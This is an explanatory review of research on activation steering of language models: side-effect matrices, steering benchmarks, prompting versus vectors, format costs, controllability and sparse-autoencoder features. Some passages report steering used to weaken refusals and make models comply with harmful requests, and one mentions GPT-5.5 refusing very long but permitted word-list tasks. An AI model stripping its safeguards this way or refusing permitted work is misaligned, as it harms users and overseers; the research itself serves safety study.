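If directions overlap, steering a model towards one behaviour should change others too, but a developer can't tell from this which ones. To find out, Ong and colleagues steered three open models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, towards one behaviour at a time and scored the results on all 67 behaviours in their list. The list covers general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety, with behaviours such as empathy, use of analogies, making the smallest possible code fix, and strictness in refusing. They arranged the results in a grid called the cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

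### Building the cross-effect matrix

Each vector is a difference of means from about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. Ong and colleagues add it at one layer near the middle of the model, scaled to the typical length of activations there, so a strength of 0.02 adds a vector 2% of that length. They steer only with vectors that reliably change their target behaviour, which left 52 for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. Behaviours without a working vector stay in the matrix as columns.

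The prompts come in six sets of 16, because a change in a behaviour is visible only where that behaviour could appear. One set contains ambiguous requests like "Book me a flight." The others cover coding problems, questions about a document, upset users, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests, such as explaining a certain kind of password attack for an authorised security test.

For each vector, they find the widest range of strengths that doesn't degrade the text, choose five evenly spaced strengths within it, and generate four answers to every prompt at each strength. That makes 20 answers per prompt and about 128,000 per model. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scores every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly all on a scale from 1 to 4.

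They then fit a straight line to each prompt's 20 scores, with steering strength on the horizontal axis. The matrix entry for steering behaviour $i$ and measuring behaviour $j$ is the average slope over the $P = 96$ prompts. Multiplying it by the width $w_i$ of the range of strengths gives the total change in score:

$$\Delta_{ij} = w_i \times \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\hat\beta_{ijp}$$

Suppose the steering strength ranges from -0.02 to 0.02 and the average slope is 10 points per unit of strength. The total change across the range is then 0.04 × 10, or 0.4 points. A developer who starts from zero and steers in only one direction should expect roughly half of that.

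Gemma-3-4B has 3,432 entries to test, so a plain 5% significance threshold would flag about 170 by chance even if steering had no side effects. Ong and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which tightens the threshold so that false alarms should make up at most about 5% of the flagged entries.

The straight-line fit would miss an effect that lowered a score equally in both steering directions, because the two losses would cancel and the slope would be zero. The quadratic cost theorem predicts roughly this shape for unrelated abilities. Ong and colleagues found little curvature, but they checked only pairs that the straight-line test had already flagged. The matrix also doesn't measure general ability, since most of the 67 behaviours are habits of style and judgement, not abilities like arithmetic.

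### How much changes

Depending on the model, steering one behaviour significantly changed the other in 33% to 50% of the tested pairs, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This was a small check, but it suggests that most of the side effects come from what the vectors encode rather than from simply pushing the activations. The method couldn't reliably detect effects smaller than about 0.10 to 0.12 points, so the remaining pairs may not be independent either.

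Some of the largest effects on Gemma-3-4B are easy to understand, such as the 0.92-point drop in the use of examples when the model was steered towards minimal answers. Steering towards adding security defences to code raised initiative, the habit of volunteering things the user didn't ask for, by the same amount, but the reason is less obvious. Steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9.

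Much of the matrix reflects a single trade-off between elaboration and terseness. Vectors that increase initiative also tend to increase examples and step-by-step teaching, and to reduce short, punchy answers. One profile of side effects, multiplied by a different number for each row, accounts for about 64% of the matrix's variance.

The pattern remained dominant after Ong and colleagues statistically removed the effect of length from the scores, so it is not simply a result of the judge giving long answers higher scores on everything. In unsteered text, the largest shared pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variation, so the 67 scores don't all measure the same thing. Many vectors seem to make the model write more fully, in addition to their other effects. The prompt pairs may be responsible, since a prompt that calls for analogies or examples probably also calls for a fuller answer.

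Correcting for elaboration would leave roughly half of the significant side effects almost unchanged. Most of the change in safety behaviours on the Gemma models is separate from elaboration, but much of the change on Qwen is part of it. A developer who only wants shorter answers from Qwen could therefore also change how strictly it refuses requests.

### Opposite effects in opposite directions

On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Such reversals occurred in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both effects were significant. Stricter tests confirmed 174 of the 182 reversals that Ong and colleagues could recheck. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) also found asymmetric side effects among refusal, jailbreak and sycophancy behaviours, in models of 7 to 70 billion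 parameters.

Researchers often estimate side effects from the cosine between two steering vectors. Cosine is symmetric, so it gives the same prediction for the effect of $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ and the effect of $v_j$ on behaviour $i$. When these effects have opposite signs, one of the predictions must be wrong. The same is true of any symmetric measure.

The argument is sound, but it explains only a small part of why cosine does badly. A perfect symmetric measure would still get 87% to 91% of the signs right, because it would miss only one of the two signs in each reversed pair. In practice, plain cosine explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and the best of several variants explained 23%. The best variant also differed between models, so a developer would have to measure the side effects to know which one to use.

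Researchers often check whether a new steering vector is safe by measuring its cosine similarity with the refusal direction, assuming that a low value means the vector won't affect refusals. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this cosine and the measured effect on refusals in any of the three models, so a low cosine is poor evidence that a vector is safe.

### Forecasting side effects without steering

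Measuring the whole matrix is expensive, so Ong and colleagues also tried to predict it from 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary, unsteered answers per model. For each behaviour they train a probe $r_j$, a linear formula that estimates the judge's score from the activation four or five layers after the steering point. They also fit a linear map $W$ that predicts the activation at that later layer from the activation at the steering layer. The forecast is

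$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j.$$

$W v_i$ is the steering vector for behaviour $i$ after it has passed through the intervening layers, and the dot product estimates how much it changes the reading for behaviour $j$. Since a behaviour's probe can differ from its steering vector, the predicted effect of steering $i$ on $j$ can differ from that of steering $j$ on $i$. Suppose activations are vectors of two numbers and $W$ leaves them unchanged. Thoroughness has steering vector (1, 0) and probe (1, -0.5), while uncertainty disclosure has steering vector (0, 1) and probe (0.5, 1). Steering thoroughness then raises the reading for uncertainty disclosure by 0.5, but steering uncertainty disclosure lowers the reading for thoroughness by 0.5. Each vector still raises its own behaviour's reading by 1.

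The researchers tested the forecasts on behaviours whose measured side effects they had held out. Among the 10% of behaviour pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. When the measured effect in these pairs was large, the forecast got the direction right 90% to 97% of the time, but these pairs included only about a fifth of all the large effects.

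The forecast's advantage over cosine is smaller than the asymmetry argument implies. On the same kind of test, the forecast got the direction right in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases on the three models, against 66%, 75% and 67% for plain cosine. These differences were not distinguishable from zero in a matched comparison. The forecast was better than cosine at ranking all the side effects of a new vector, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.39 against 0.14 to 0.28. It also works for behaviours that have no steering vector. But the ranking results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise well, and the forecast's correlations are far below the 0.83 to 0.91 that measurement noise would have allowed.

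Some behaviours are sensitive to almost any steering, so ranking behaviours by their average response to other vectors found the largest side effects better than the forecast did. Of the top five behaviours on that ranking, 42% to 54% were in the most affected tenth, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecast. To use these averages, a developer would need an existing matrix for the model, but could then combine them with the forecast, which predicts the direction of each change.

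The biggest doubt is about the accuracy of the judge's scores. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 prominent behaviours without seeing those scores, correcting drafts written by a language model. The researcher's ratings and the judge's reached the preset level of agreement, a rank correlation of 0.70, for only four behaviours. Two judge models had agreed with each other much more closely, perhaps partly because both applied similar criteria for traits such as "initiative" or "thoroughness". One person's ratings of 20 answers per behaviour can't settle how accurate the judge is, but they are a reason to trust the exact sizes of the effects less than their existence.

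The matrix is also better for identifying side effects in general than for predicting which kinds of prompt will reveal them. When the researchers split the Gemma-3-4B data in half, the differences between prompt sets in one half poorly matched those in the other. None of the sets tests jailbreaks, and Goyal and Daumé found that refusals were weaker under jailbreaks.

### Comparing steering methods

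Ong and colleagues used one recipe for all their vectors. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringControl*, a benchmark they later renamed SteeringSafety, compared five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered towards less hallucination, less social bias and, to see how easily steering could break safeguards, more harmful output. For a score that rises from $y$ to $y'$, they define effectiveness as

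$$\frac{y' - y}{1 - y},$$

the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 gives 0.5. They call the shift in behaviours they didn't target entanglement, and measure it on separate tests of social behaviour, reasoning, factual integrity, and moral and political judgement.

No method was best for every behaviour. DIM and ACE, which both remove a direction from the activations, had the best ratios of effectiveness to entanglement for harmful output. PCA, which uses a vector along the main axis of variation, had the best ratio for hallucination on Llama. LAT, a method related to PCA, had ratios above 7 for bias on two models, although it changed bias little. A vector that does almost nothing can get a good ratio because it also has few side effects, so the ratio needs to be read alongside the effectiveness.

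Two methods with the same target can also have opposite side effects. Siu and colleagues used PCA and Contrastive Activation Addition to make Llama invent fewer facts. PCA also made the model contradict a supplied text less often, but Contrastive Activation Addition made it do so more often. Even if we measured how steering each behaviour with one method affects all the others, the results might therefore not apply to another method.

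Social behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring particular brands and prolonging conversations, were among the most affected. Moral and political answers also shifted a lot, but differently in each model. Steering against hallucination moved political answers to the left in some models and to the right in others. Harmful behaviours did not always increase together. Using DIM to make Llama and Qwen comply with harmful requests reduced "sneaking", which means subtly changing an opinion while rephrasing it.

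These results depend partly on a filter in Siu and colleagues' standard set-up, which rejected any vector that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions. Without the filter, entanglement rose sharply in most cases and often more than doubled. Reasoning scores stayed fairly stable in the standard set-up, although both reasoning tests were multiple choice.

### When the average improves for the wrong reason

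An aggregate score can improve even when steering misses its target. Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steered pretrained and fine-tuned models away from social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. The aggregate scores did not show this difference.

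Steering can increase a model's share of fair answers while also making stereotyped answers more common. Suppose a model gives 40 stereotyped answers, 40 fair ones and 20 irrelevant ones. After steering, it gives 50 stereotyped answers, 50 fair ones and no irrelevant ones. The share of fair answers has risen from 40% to 50%, but there are also ten more stereotyped answers. Counting each kind separately would reveal this increase.

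Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, so unrelated behaviours overlap more and steering becomes less precise. If they are right, results from a pretrained model could make steering look more precise than it would be in the fine-tuned chatbot that people use.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

Multiple-choice tests can miss side effects. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), Mistral-7B scored 51.6% on the same 250 MMLU questions under all five set-ups compared. The paper concludes that MMLU can't detect steering's side effects on the model's behaviour, which the paper measures by how often the model hedges.

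The question format also makes a large difference in unsteered models. *From Small to Large* (2026) gave twelve models 2,576 medical questions with and without the answer options. Removing the options lowered accuracy by 31.3 percentage points on average, so a model can recognise a correct diagnosis in a list without being able to produce it.

In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) studied how damage to a model affects the two skills. They tested eight damaged models on 16 tasks, each in four formats: choosing an answer, writing only the answer, writing it inside a small data structure (JSON), and writing it twice. They first corrected the scores for guessing. On a four-option test, where guessing gives 25%, a fall from 85% to 55% therefore counts as losing half of the model's ability above chance, though the raw score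 falls by only about a third.

They model the share of ability that remains as $e^{-nh}$, where $h$ is the amount of damage and $n$ is the fragility of a task in a given format. In one group of tests, compared with choosing the answer, the median fragility was 1.5 times as high for writing it, 2.5 times as high for JSON and 8 times as high for writing it twice. The table applies these ratios to damage that leaves 80% of the ability to choose the answer. The last column uses the lower ratios they found when they ignored formatting mistakes and checked only for the right answer.

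| Answer format | Ability left, strict marking | Ability left, formatting ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Choose from options | 80% | 80% |
| Write the answer | 72% | 72% |
| Write it in JSON | 57% | 69% |
| Write it twice | 17% | 65% |

A model only has to rank the right answer above a few alternatives to choose it, but has to produce every token correctly to write it. However, much of the apparent collapse in the last two test formats comes from badly formatted answers. A developer who sees a steered model's score fall on such a test should therefore check whether the answers are wrong or only badly formatted.

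The gap in robustness between choosing an answer and writing a bare one is less certain. When Wang and Bagci stopped correcting written answers for guessing, choosing was more robust in only five of the eight models, not the seven they had predicted. They also limit their claims to short answers, because longer tasks such as coding didn't keep a consistent order. They didn't test steering, so applying the result to it is an inference, though plausible if steering disturbs token probabilities in a similar way. If it holds, the reasoning scores in *SteeringControl* could have stayed stable even if the models had become worse at writing out a solution.

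## How detailed the control can be

Most of the behaviours steered so far, such as thoroughness and initiative, are broad tendencies. A developer might instead want a particular form of a behaviour, a set amount of it, or an exact phrase. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that tests how well steering works as the target becomes more specific.

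### From a tendency to an exact word

SteerEval's first level specifies what the model should express, the second how it should express it, and the third which exact words it should use. When the target is autonomy, an answer passes the first level if it favours autonomy over dependency in any way. At the second level, it has to express autonomy through self-directed choice, for example by describing people who make their own decisions. At the third, it has to contain the word "self-authored". When the target is enthusiasm, the second level requires celebratory emphasis and the third requires the word "hooray".

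The benchmark covers personality, sentiment and language features, with eight concepts at each level of each domain. Each concept has 105 questions, and each question has one answer that fits the concept and one that doesn't, with as few words as possible changed between them. Xu and colleagues used 70 of the questions to build a vector, 5 to choose its strength and 30 to test it. A judge model scored the steered model's answers from 0 to 4 on how well they expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, much as in *AxBench* but on a different scale. If any of the three scores is close to zero, the combined score is too.

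The table shows overall scores for Gemma-2-9B, averaged across the three domains. The PCA, difference-of-means and RePS vectors are the same kinds as in earlier sections, and only RePS involves training.

| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| PCA | 1.78 | 1.49 | 0.07 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
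| Prompt, no examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |

In their own summary, Xu and colleagues report slightly lower averages for the vectors. From the broadest level to the finest, PCA falls from 1.67 to 0.05, the difference of means from 2.76 to 0.07, and RePS from 2.94 to 1.72, while prompting stays near 3.0.

A plain difference of means is about as good as a prompt for steering a model toward a broad tendency, but about as good as no steering when the target is an exact word. This is mainly a failure of efficacy, and steering more strongly doesn't fix it. In many cases the text got worse while the concept score stayed low. RePS did much better on Gemma, but averaged only about 1.0 at the finest level on the other two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. These results may help explain why prompting beat every steering method in *AxBench*, where many of the concepts are very specific.

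### Why a fixed vector suits a broad tendency

Xu and colleagues relate their levels to those of David Marr, a vision scientist who distinguished the goal of a computation from its method and its physical implementation. They suggest that finer levels need deeper processing, but this is an analogy and doesn't explain what goes wrong inside the model.

A simpler explanation is that a steering vector gives the same push at every token. An answer can express enthusiasm almost anywhere and in many different words, so small pushes add up. An exact word has to appear in a suitable place and then not be repeated. If steering gave "hooray" a 1.5% chance at every position in a 200-token answer, the word would appear at least once in 95% of answers, but it would appear three times on average and exactly once in only 15% of them. No constant chance would produce exactly one "hooray" in more than 37%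 of answers of that length. "Self-authored" is harder still if the model splits it into several tokens, because the push towards "authored" is useful only straight after "self-".

Later layers take the context into account, so the word's real chance of appearing would vary from token to token. But the vector carries no information about whether the word has already appeared. With a prompt, the model can attend to the instruction and its own answer so far before choosing each token. How the vector is built probably matters too. If two answers differ by one word, the difference between their average activations may barely reflect that word, whereas training can directly reward answers that contain it.

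Some vectors do suit narrower tasks. *A sober look at steering vectors for LLMs* describes a comparison in which in-context vectors were best at shifting high-level behaviour, while function vectors were best at more fine-grained tasks that models usually learn from examples in the prompt.

### Setting the degree, and setting two traits at once

Fine-grained control can also mean setting how strong a trait is, such as making an email slightly funny and moderately persuasive. *Beyond Steering* (2025) found prompting promising for setting the degree of one trait, but much worse for two. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed results from a similar evaluation.

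Researchers prompted three models of 11 to 14 billion parameters to write arguments, stories and descriptions of data, expressing a trait at each of five levels, from 0 to 4. A judge model ranked the five texts by comparing them in pairs, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between this ranking and the requested levels. A perfect order scores 1, and swapping two neighbouring levels lowers the score to 0.9.

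Most scores were high when the prompt set a single trait, but adding a second trait lowered some of them sharply. In stories, Gemma's control of clarity fell from 0.92 to 0.35 when the prompt also set a level of politeness, and Llama's control of humour fell from 0.81 to 0.36 when it also set a level of persuasiveness. Qwen's control of humour fell only from 0.92 to 0.90.

Conflict between the traits could explain part of the drop, since jokes can make an argument less persuasive, but Qwen was able to vary humour and persuasiveness almost independently, at least in stories. The bigger weakness in this evidence is that a rank correlation measures only order. Five texts that range from barely funny to slightly funnier would score 1 if they came in the right order, even though the user had asked for the full range.

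In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues point out that steering several traits at once is difficult because the traits interfere with each other, and because methods that add vectors assume their effects add up too. That assumption failed in an extreme way for Hewitt's pair of vectors, whose sum produced an unrelated third task. Oozeer and colleagues instead train a single non-linear classifier to recognise all the traits from the model's activations. They then push the activations in whatever direction would change the classifier's output, so the push depends on the current activation.

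### Steering with a prompt

A developer could combine vectors, which suit broad properties, with prompts, which suit details. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) tested this combination in *Beyond Multiple Choice* on summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They applied difference-of-means vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity to thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They computed each vector from 100 pairs of texts and varied its strength from -5 to 5.

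Steering changed the topic, sentiment and readability of the summaries in every model, but beyond a strength of about 2 the summaries got much worse. At first, the models invented facts that fitted the target. Steering towards positive sentiment, for example, sometimes produced happy events that were not in the article. Stronger steering made the models repeat words associated with the target. Steering sentiment caused more invention than steering readability, presumably because a writer can simplify a sentence without changing what happened. Larger models tolerated stronger steering.

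Tests of steering may miss invented facts. A summary with a false happy ending could score well on all three of SteerEval's scales because it is fluent, on topic and positive.

Prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries, but in small models it gave weaker control than steering. On news articles, a prompt raised the sentiment score of Llama 1B from -0.08 to 0.27, on a scale from -1 to 1, while steering at strength 2 raised it to 0.79. In larger models the two methods were about equally effective. Combining them gave the strongest control. Gemma 12B reached a sentiment score of about 0.5 with a prompt and a steering strength of 0.5, but needed a strength of about 1.5 without the prompt. Braun and colleagues found that combining the two at moderate strength offered the best balance of control and quality. At high strengths, the combination could damage summaries more than steering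 alone.

Another variant switched the vector off for tokens whose activation was already further towards the target than that of the average positive example. This reduced the damage but weakened the control.

Braun and colleagues found that their toxicity vector also made sentiment more negative, but otherwise the vectors generally didn't affect the other properties measured. Ong and colleagues found dozens of side effects per vector, but they checked 67 properties, whereas Braun and colleagues checked only four.

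### How many instructions a model can follow

One limit of prompting is the number of instructions a model can follow at once. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to write business reports that included up to 500 specified words. When all 500 were required, the best model included 68% of them.

Newer models do far better than this. Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI agents, repeated the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Current models included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip, whereas DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half of a list of 2,000. GPT-5.5 sometimes refused the longest lists on the grounds that so many terms wouldn't fit into a coherent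 report.

This is SteerEval's finest level of control, repeated thousands of times, and prompting works well for it. But including a listed word is an unusually simple instruction. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing documents that had to meet a mixture of requirements on content, wording, language and layout. When each requirement applied to one section, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 and Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.88. When the requirements applied to the whole document, the scores fell to 0.71 and 0.65, despite there being far fewer requirements, and no model scored above 0.85.

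LIFT also comes close to measuring side effects for prompts. Goldstein and colleagues kept the number of requirements on one section fixed and added more elsewhere in the document. For each step up in the number of added requirements, the section's score fell by 0.4% for Kimi K3, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 5.5% for the much weaker GPT-5 nano. The strongest models can therefore keep local instructions fairly separate. A judge model scored some of the requirements and agreed only moderately well with human raters, so small differences between models mean little.

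A developer may need the model to follow every instruction at once, which is much harder than following each one separately. If a model follows each of ten instructions 95% of the time, and its failures are independent, it follows all ten only about 60% of the time. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with up to ten compatible instructions and found that the share of perfect answers fell steadily as they added more. With ten instructions, a checking program found 21% of answers perfect, while a judge model passed 66%. Relying on such a lenient judge would make control look much more precise than it is.

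*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested 10 to 160 rules in different formats and positions in the prompt. Kutomanov (2026) reports in *Instruction Capacity* that by 80 rules, almost every answer from each of that study's five models broke at least one. Kutomanov also describes a benchmark in which models followed even a single instruction less reliably over 50-turn conversations, with accuracy falling by more than 11%. A prompt that works in a short test may therefore work less well in a longer conversation.

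### Whether strict formats harm reasoning

Prompting can also reduce a model's general ability. Developers often need answers in JSON or another format that software can read. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked models to answer questions in mathematics, science and logic in four formats. All six open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) became less accurate on average. Most of the loss came from asking for the format, which lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points. Blocking every token that would break the format lowered it by only another 1.6.

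Three of the four closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or nothing from the request alone. But *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found that a detailed JSON template lowered Haiku's accuracy on hard competition problems from 88.7% to 52.5%. The two results are compatible because Fan used only the hardest level of problem and a long template with many required fields, and Haiku often ran out of tokens before it finished. When Fan asked for the same details in ordinary prose, Haiku scored 80.7%.

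Fan argues that requiring a format hurts performance when the task is already hard for the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% on the same problems with or without JSON, and none of the four models' scores changed significantly on easy school mathematics. The stronger Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on a harder competition, but that was a net loss of only seven problems out of 133, which is weak evidence that formats hurt the best models.

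GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model, was much less accurate when the format left less room to work through the problem. It solved 60% of the hard problems when it could answer freely, 51% when the answer only had to be valid JSON, 34% with the detailed template, and 10% when it had to put its answer straight into a function call. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that small models can give wrong answers in a valid format, which would pass an automatic format check.

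Much of this loss of accuracy is avoidable. When Fan let the models reason freely and put the answer into JSON afterwards, Haiku recovered about 80% of it and GPT-4o mini about 87%. Lee and colleagues found that the same approach recovered most of the lost accuracy in open-weight models.

### Controllable sets

All these results come from particular prompts, so a failure might mean only that nobody found the right prompt. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) use control theory, the mathematics of directing systems such as aircraft and power plants, to study what a given kind of input can make a model do.

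One way to define control starts with a measurable property, such as sentence length. The reachable set contains every value of that property that some permitted input can produce from a given starting point, such as the opening message of a conversation. The controllable set contains the values that are reachable from every starting point. Because this requirement is very strict, there is also an $\alpha$-controllable set, which allows a value to be unreachable from a share $\alpha$ of starting points.

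In their example, a conversation can begin in four ways, and the user then requests a sentence of one to ten words. Suppose the model can produce each of the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 from exactly three of the four openings, though not the same three for every length. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the controllable set is {2, 3, 5, 8}.

To estimate a reachable set, they try many random inputs from one starting point and record the results. If the property is continuous, they divide its range into $N$ bins. The number of inputs they need is

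$$m \ge \max\left(N,\; \frac{\log(\delta_R/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right).$$

With probability at least $1-\delta_R$, the sample then includes every bin that a random input hits with probability $p$ or more. The chance of missing such a bin $m$ times in a row is at most $(1-p)^m$, and there are at most $N$ such bins. The argument does not depend on how the model works.

They then repeat this for $k$ random starting points and keep only the values that appear in every reachable set, where

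$$k \ge \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

With confidence $(1-\delta_C)(1-\delta_R)^k$, the result contains almost no values that fail from more than a share $\alpha$ of starting points, where $\epsilon$ sets how much error "almost" allows. Suppose there are ten possible lengths, $p$, $\epsilon$ and $\delta_C$ are all 0.05, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and $\delta_R$ is 0.001. The formulas then require 57 starting points with 180 inputs each, for a total of 10,260 conversations, and the overall confidence is about 90%.

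This estimate can leave out controllable values, although Cheng and colleagues say it never does. In their own example, each of the four lengths fails from one opening, so keeping only the lengths that work from all four leaves nothing. A value that is reachable from 95% of starting points also counts as controllable when $\alpha$ is 0.1, but it would be reachable from all 57 sampled starting points only about 5% of the time. The method is therefore better at confirming that a model is controllable than at showing that it isn't.

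In one study's main experiment, researchers asked three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters for stories with a formality between 0 and 1. After each story, they told the model whether the story was too formal or too informal. None could reach the whole range within five turns. When the first request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach all of it by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B could not. Even with feedback, the models often overshot the target.

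A model may also be able to reach every level without producing the one the user requested. Without examples or feedback, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. These errors don't depend on the strict way of combining starting points. Image models also missed their targets. When asked for up to 20 objects, the best one had a median error of about 3.5, and the models controlled the objects' position even less well.

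Cheng and colleagues call controllability fragile because success depended heavily on the model, the task and the prompt. Gemma3-4B, for example, was almost perfectly accurate at producing text of a requested length but inaccurate at matching a requested level of formality. Larger models generally did better, though the largest language model they tested was still small by current standards.

The guarantee covers only the inputs, starting points and measurement that the researchers chose. A developer who changes any of them has to run the test again, and a hostile user can choose a different starting point. The test also measures only the target property. A model could reach every level of formality and still invent facts at some of them, which the developer could miss without measuring accuracy as well. Testing several properties together can quickly require many more inputs, since ten levels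 each of formality, accuracy and politeness make up to 1,000 combinations, and the number of inputs needed grows slightly faster than the number of combinations.

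## Sparse features and single neurons as means of control

A steering vector built by comparing two sets of texts can pick up any difference between them, intended or not. Some researchers hope to avoid this by first splitting activations into parts that each have a single meaning. If one part represented only the model's willingness to discuss stage props, a developer could increase it without affecting the model's other behavior.

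Neurons, the individual units inside each layer, are the obvious parts of a model to try to control, but for years most researchers thought that each one responded to too many unrelated things. Two well-known examples appear in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability research publication. An image model had a neuron that responded to both cats' faces and car fronts, and a small language model had one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers suspected that the cause was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, and trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features.

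### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns its features during training, without anyone choosing them in advance. Training adjusts a large dictionary of features until the autoencoder can accurately reproduce the model's activations using only a few of them at a time.

The autoencoder first encodes the activation $h$ by computing a number for every feature:

$$f_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

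The vector $w_i$ and the number $b_i$ come from training, and $\sigma$ turns low values into zero. The autoencoder that O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained for the small Microsoft model Phi-3 Mini keeps the 32 largest values and sets the rest to zero. The autoencoder then decodes by adding up the directions $d_i$ of the remaining features, each multiplied by its value, along with a fixed offset $b$:

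$$\hat h = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

The difference $e = h - \hat h$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to capture.

To steer, a developer clamps one feature, which means replacing its value $f_j$ with a chosen number $c$. O'Brien and colleagues then decode as usual, add the reconstruction error back and pass the result to the next layer. Everything except the clamped feature cancels out, which leaves

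$$h' = h + (c - f_j)\,d_j.$$

Clamping is therefore ordinary steering along $d_j$, with a strength that depends on how active the feature already is. Suppose an activation is (3, 4.1), and the autoencoder approximates it with a single feature that has direction (0.6, 0.8) and value 5. The feature accounts for (3, 4), so the error is (0, 0.1). Clamping the feature to 8 adds three units of its direction, and the activation becomes (4.8, 6.5).

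Changing one feature's value along $d_j$ also moves the activation along every other feature direction that overlaps with $d_j$. Phi-3 Mini's activations have 3,072 dimensions and the dictionary has 24,576 features, so the feature directions can't all be perpendicular. An autoencoder may therefore separate two concepts for a person reading the activation without separating them for the model's later layers, which receive only the sum of the features.

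### Steering Claude against social bias

Early sparse autoencoders worked on small models. Anthropic then built one for Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized model at the time (Transformer Circuits Thread). When the researchers amplified a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, the model talked about the bridge. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) followed this demonstration with measurements of 29 features, picked from millions, that related to social bias and political ideology. The researchers added each feature's direction to the model's activations at strengths from -20 to 20.

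Steering at strengths between -5 and 5 did little damage to accuracy on MMLU and a set of medical questions, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that the same range worked for all 29 features.

Side effects appeared even inside this range. Moving a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from -5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. An anti-abortion feature made the model choose anti-abortion answers 50% more often and anti-immigration answers 21.6% more often. The feature labelled for immigration changed the anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%.

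Anthropic's explanation is that a feature's label describes the texts on which the feature is active, which doesn't guarantee that turning the feature up will have a matching effect. For example, turning up a feature that is active in discussions of gender bias might make the model dwell on gender and so give answers that score as more biased on the test.

The most encouraging result came from a feature labelled "multiple perspectives and balance". Turning it up tended to reduce bias in all nine categories tested, including a 17% drop for age, while accuracy on the bias test held steady. This is a useful but broad effect that the developers happened to want, so it isn't evidence that features allow narrow control.

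The study could also have missed some damage. Both ability tests were multiple choice, and the researchers estimated accuracy from ten samples per question, which made the results noisy. In a small comparison on the political questions, rewording the prompt was about as effective and as specific as steering features.

### Sparse features against simpler methods

*AxBench* compared sparse autoencoders with other methods, which Anthropic's study mostly did not do. It tested 500 concepts on two Gemma-2 models. The concepts were labels that an automated system had given to a sparse autoencoder's features, so the autoencoder had a feature labelled with each concept. On a scale from 0 to 2, prompting averaged 0.894, LoRA 0.615, ReFT-r1 0.543, the difference of means 0.239 and the sparse autoencoder 0.165. ReFT-r1 is a vector trained both to detect a concept and to steer towards it.

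Bad labels could explain part of this. The automated system tended to describe single words and miss more abstract patterns, which the researchers accept probably hurt the autoencoder's scores. When they ignored the labels and picked whichever feature best detected the concept in 144 examples, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but steering got slightly worse, from 0.165 to 0.157. Evidently, choosing a feature because it detects a concept well does not ensure that it can make the model express that concept.

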